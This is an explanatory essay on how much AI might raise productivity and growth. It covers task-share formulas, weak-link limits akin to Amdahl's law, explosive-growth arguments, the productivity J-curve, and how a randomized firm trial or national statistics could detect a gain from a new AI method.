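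By 2026 the inputs look too low. The 20% came from a 2023 judgement of what language models could do, before agents could complete long programming tasks. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, so it says little about the cost of language models today. Executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. That is nearly 4% of a 40-hour week, already close to Acemoglu's figure for the whole decade if other workers are similar. Furman's half a point would be three quarters of Acemoglu's ten-year total. Larger inputs give larger gains:

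| Share of tasks affected | Saving in labour costs | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 27% | 0.66% |
| 20% | 27% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 50% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% |

The scenario in the last row would add about 1.3 percentage points to growth each year. For that to happen, AI would have to do a lot of physical work as well as office work, which would probably require better robots. A new paradigm could help by producing models that make fewer mistakes, which would save more on the tasks that AI already does, or models that can handle unfamiliar objects, which would increase the share of tasks that AI can do. The formula leaves out new products and scientific discoveries, and it works best for small changes.

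### Weak links

The effect of a large change depends on how well one kind of work can substitute for another. A restaurant with unlimited free food still can't serve more people than its waiters and tables allow. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies growth, calls such limits weak links.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is one half, a 10% fall in the relative price of one kind of work raises the relative amount that people use by only about 5%. Suppose tasks that make up a share s of the economy become x times as productive, while the amount of all other work stays the same. With an elasticity of one half, output becomes

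1 / (s/x + 1 − s)

times its old level. If AI makes 20% of the economy infinitely productive, s/x falls to zero and output rises to 1/0.8 = 1.25 times its old level. An unlimited improvement in a fifth of the economy thus raises output by only 25%. The formula happens to be the same as Amdahl's law, and it gives these results:

| Share of the economy improved | Twice as productive | Ten times | Unlimited |
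|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +11% | +22% | +25% |
| 50% | +33% | +82% | +100% |
| 80% | +67% | +257% | +400% |
| 95% | +90% | +590% | +1,900% |

If AI has already made a fifth of the economy ten times as productive, total productivity is 22% higher. Making the same fifth a hundred times as productive would add less than three percentage points to that gain, while doubling productivity in a second fifth would raise it to 39%. A new paradigm would therefore be worth more if it could do jobs that current models can't than if it made writing code even cheaper.

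If everyone whose job AI took over moved into the remaining 80% of tasks and did them equally well, output would rise by 56% instead of 25%. Retraining an accountant as a nurse takes years, so the economy would get only part of the extra gain at first. Nobody has precisely measured the elasticity between broad groups of tasks, and it may change as people find new ways to do things. For example, the restaurant could let customers collect their food from the kitchen.

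### The case for much faster growth

The table also shows that unlimited improvement in 95% of the economy multiplies output by 20. Under this formula, the multiple grows without limit as the share approaches 100%. Optimists who expect an economic explosion think AI and robots will eventually do nearly every task, which would remove the weak links.

Labour would then stop limiting growth, because an economy could build more workers. If its machines could double their own number in four years, output could double every four years, which is growth of 19% a year. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in 2023 and judged it plausible that growth would be about ten times faster than today's, but thought high confidence in this was unwarranted. Shortages of land, energy or raw materials could still limit growth, and people may insist on human teachers or judges however good the machines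 are.

AI could also speed up growth by finding ideas. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb start from a simple relation:

growth from ideas = research productivity × number of researchers

Economic growth in the United States has not sped up since the 1930s, although the country's research effort has grown about 23-fold, so each researcher now contributes much less to growth. Doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip every two years took 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Across the whole economy, research productivity has halved about every 13 years.

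If AI did the work of nine more researchers for every human one, the tenfold increase in research effort would make up for about 43 years of this decline. A country could use the increase to keep growth steady for decades or to grow faster for a while. But if ideas get harder to find because people have already found the easy ones, faster research will use up the remaining easy ones sooner, and AI researchers would have to keep multiplying to sustain the faster growth.

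If this argument is right, recursive self-improvement matters for the whole economy, because copies of an AI researcher could multiply much faster than human scientists. The weak links in research, such as clinical trials and other slow experiments, matter too. Investors have bet heavily on the optimistic case. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put capital spending by the five largest US technology firms at $380 billion in 2025 and model it as preparation for a rare productivity boom. The model can show how large a boom the spending implies, but not whether it will happen.

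### Electricity, computers and the productivity J-curve

A technology may take decades to transform the economy. Baily, Byrne and colleagues argue that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and an aid to invention, but they add that economies have historically been slow to absorb such technologies.

Thomas Edison opened his New York power station in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, draws on the economist Paul David's explanation for the delay. Factories had a large central engine that drove every machine through belts, and owners had arranged the machines to suit it. Replacing the engine with one big electric motor changed little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own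 motor and rebuilt the factory around the order of the work, which they would have had to do even with a better motor.

Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth then rose to nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004.

Syverson, Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock have described how such delays can also distort the statistics, in a pattern called the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm of 100 people takes five of them off their usual work for a year to redesign its operations around AI. Its measured output per worker falls by about 5%, because accountants record the salaries but not the value of the new design. Later, the design helps the firm produce more, and statisticians count the whole increase as productivity growth. Syverson says productivity can be understated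 for well over a decade.

The J-curve may explain why the effect of AI still looks small, but a useless technology on which firms spent a lot of effort would produce the same initial dip. Economists could tell the two apart by following firms that adopted AI early, whose productivity should already be recovering if the J-curve explanation is right. Furman told 第一财经 that perhaps 10% of firms have worked out how to get large gains from AI, while others are still paying people to experiment or have not really begun.

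AI may spread faster than electricity did because it runs on equipment that firms already have. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reports that by late 2024 nearly 40% of US adults under 65 said they used generative AI, a faster start than personal computers or the internet had. If a successor to today's models worked through the same software, firms could switch to it in a day without reorganising again. A model that learned on the job might take longer to introduce, because firms would need to decide who teaches it and who checks what it has learned.

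### Institutions or abilities

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than its abilities will. They expect those abilities to keep improving quickly, but disagree with people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. They also disagree with people who treat existing institutions as fixed.

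Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Some people say AI will soon cure nearly every disease, and others answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are slow but think the useful question is how to make testing faster, for instance by doing more of it on computers or changing how regulators work. They also see a growing gap between tasks that are easy to check and open-ended ones. In their own tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. Narayanan (2026) adds in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no achievement in a company's laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

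The record since 2025 seems to support them. Language models proved famous theorems, while the share of McKinsey's respondents who saw any effect on profits stayed at 37%. But this also fits Sutskever's and Tworek's explanation that models are trained on tasks resembling tests and still lack abilities that ordinary work requires. A firm may not have reorganised around AI because its managers are slow, or because an assistant that forgets every correction doesn't justify the effort.

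If institutions are the main obstacle, firms that redesign their work should get large gains from the models they already have. McKinsey's most successful respondents redesigned their work more than others did, but well-managed firms may be better at both redesigning work and making money. Furman leans towards the institutional view because he thinks firms use only a small part of what current models can do. If the models' abilities are the obstacle, even reorganised firms should reach a limit with today's models, and a better method should raise that limit.

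### How to recognise a gain from a new method

A company with several hundred similar branches could test both explanations. It would divide them at random into four groups, which would get the best current model or the new one, with or without redesigned work:

| | Work as before | Redesigned work |
|---|---|---|
| Best current model | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| New model | Group 3 | Group 4 |

If Group 3 produced much more than Group 1, the new model would be valuable even to firms that changed nothing else. If only Groups 2 and 4 improved, and by the same amount, the gains would be due to the redesign. If Group 4 gained far more than Groups 2 and 3 combined, much of the benefit would depend on using the new model and the redesign together.

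The trial would also have to count the costs of computation and checking, and to last for months if the new method's advantage was learning from experience. Even then, it would show only that one product was better than another. METR's pilot has this limit, since any advantage of Fable 5 over Opus 4.6 may come from its size, data or training. To show that the new method caused the improvement, the developer would have to build one model with the old method and one with the new, using similar data and computation, and give both to the branches.

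National statistics are much too coarse to detect a small gain from a new AI method. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave the first estimate of growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026, and about a month later the Bureau revised the figure to 2.4%. That revision of 0.3 percentage points is more than four times the yearly gain that Acemoglu calculated for AI. A new method that added 0.1 percentage points a year could be worth tens of billions of dollars and still not show up in these figures for a long time. A rise of several points would be hard to miss, but to attribute it to the new method, economists would have to show that it began after firms adopted the method and was largest in the industries that used it most.
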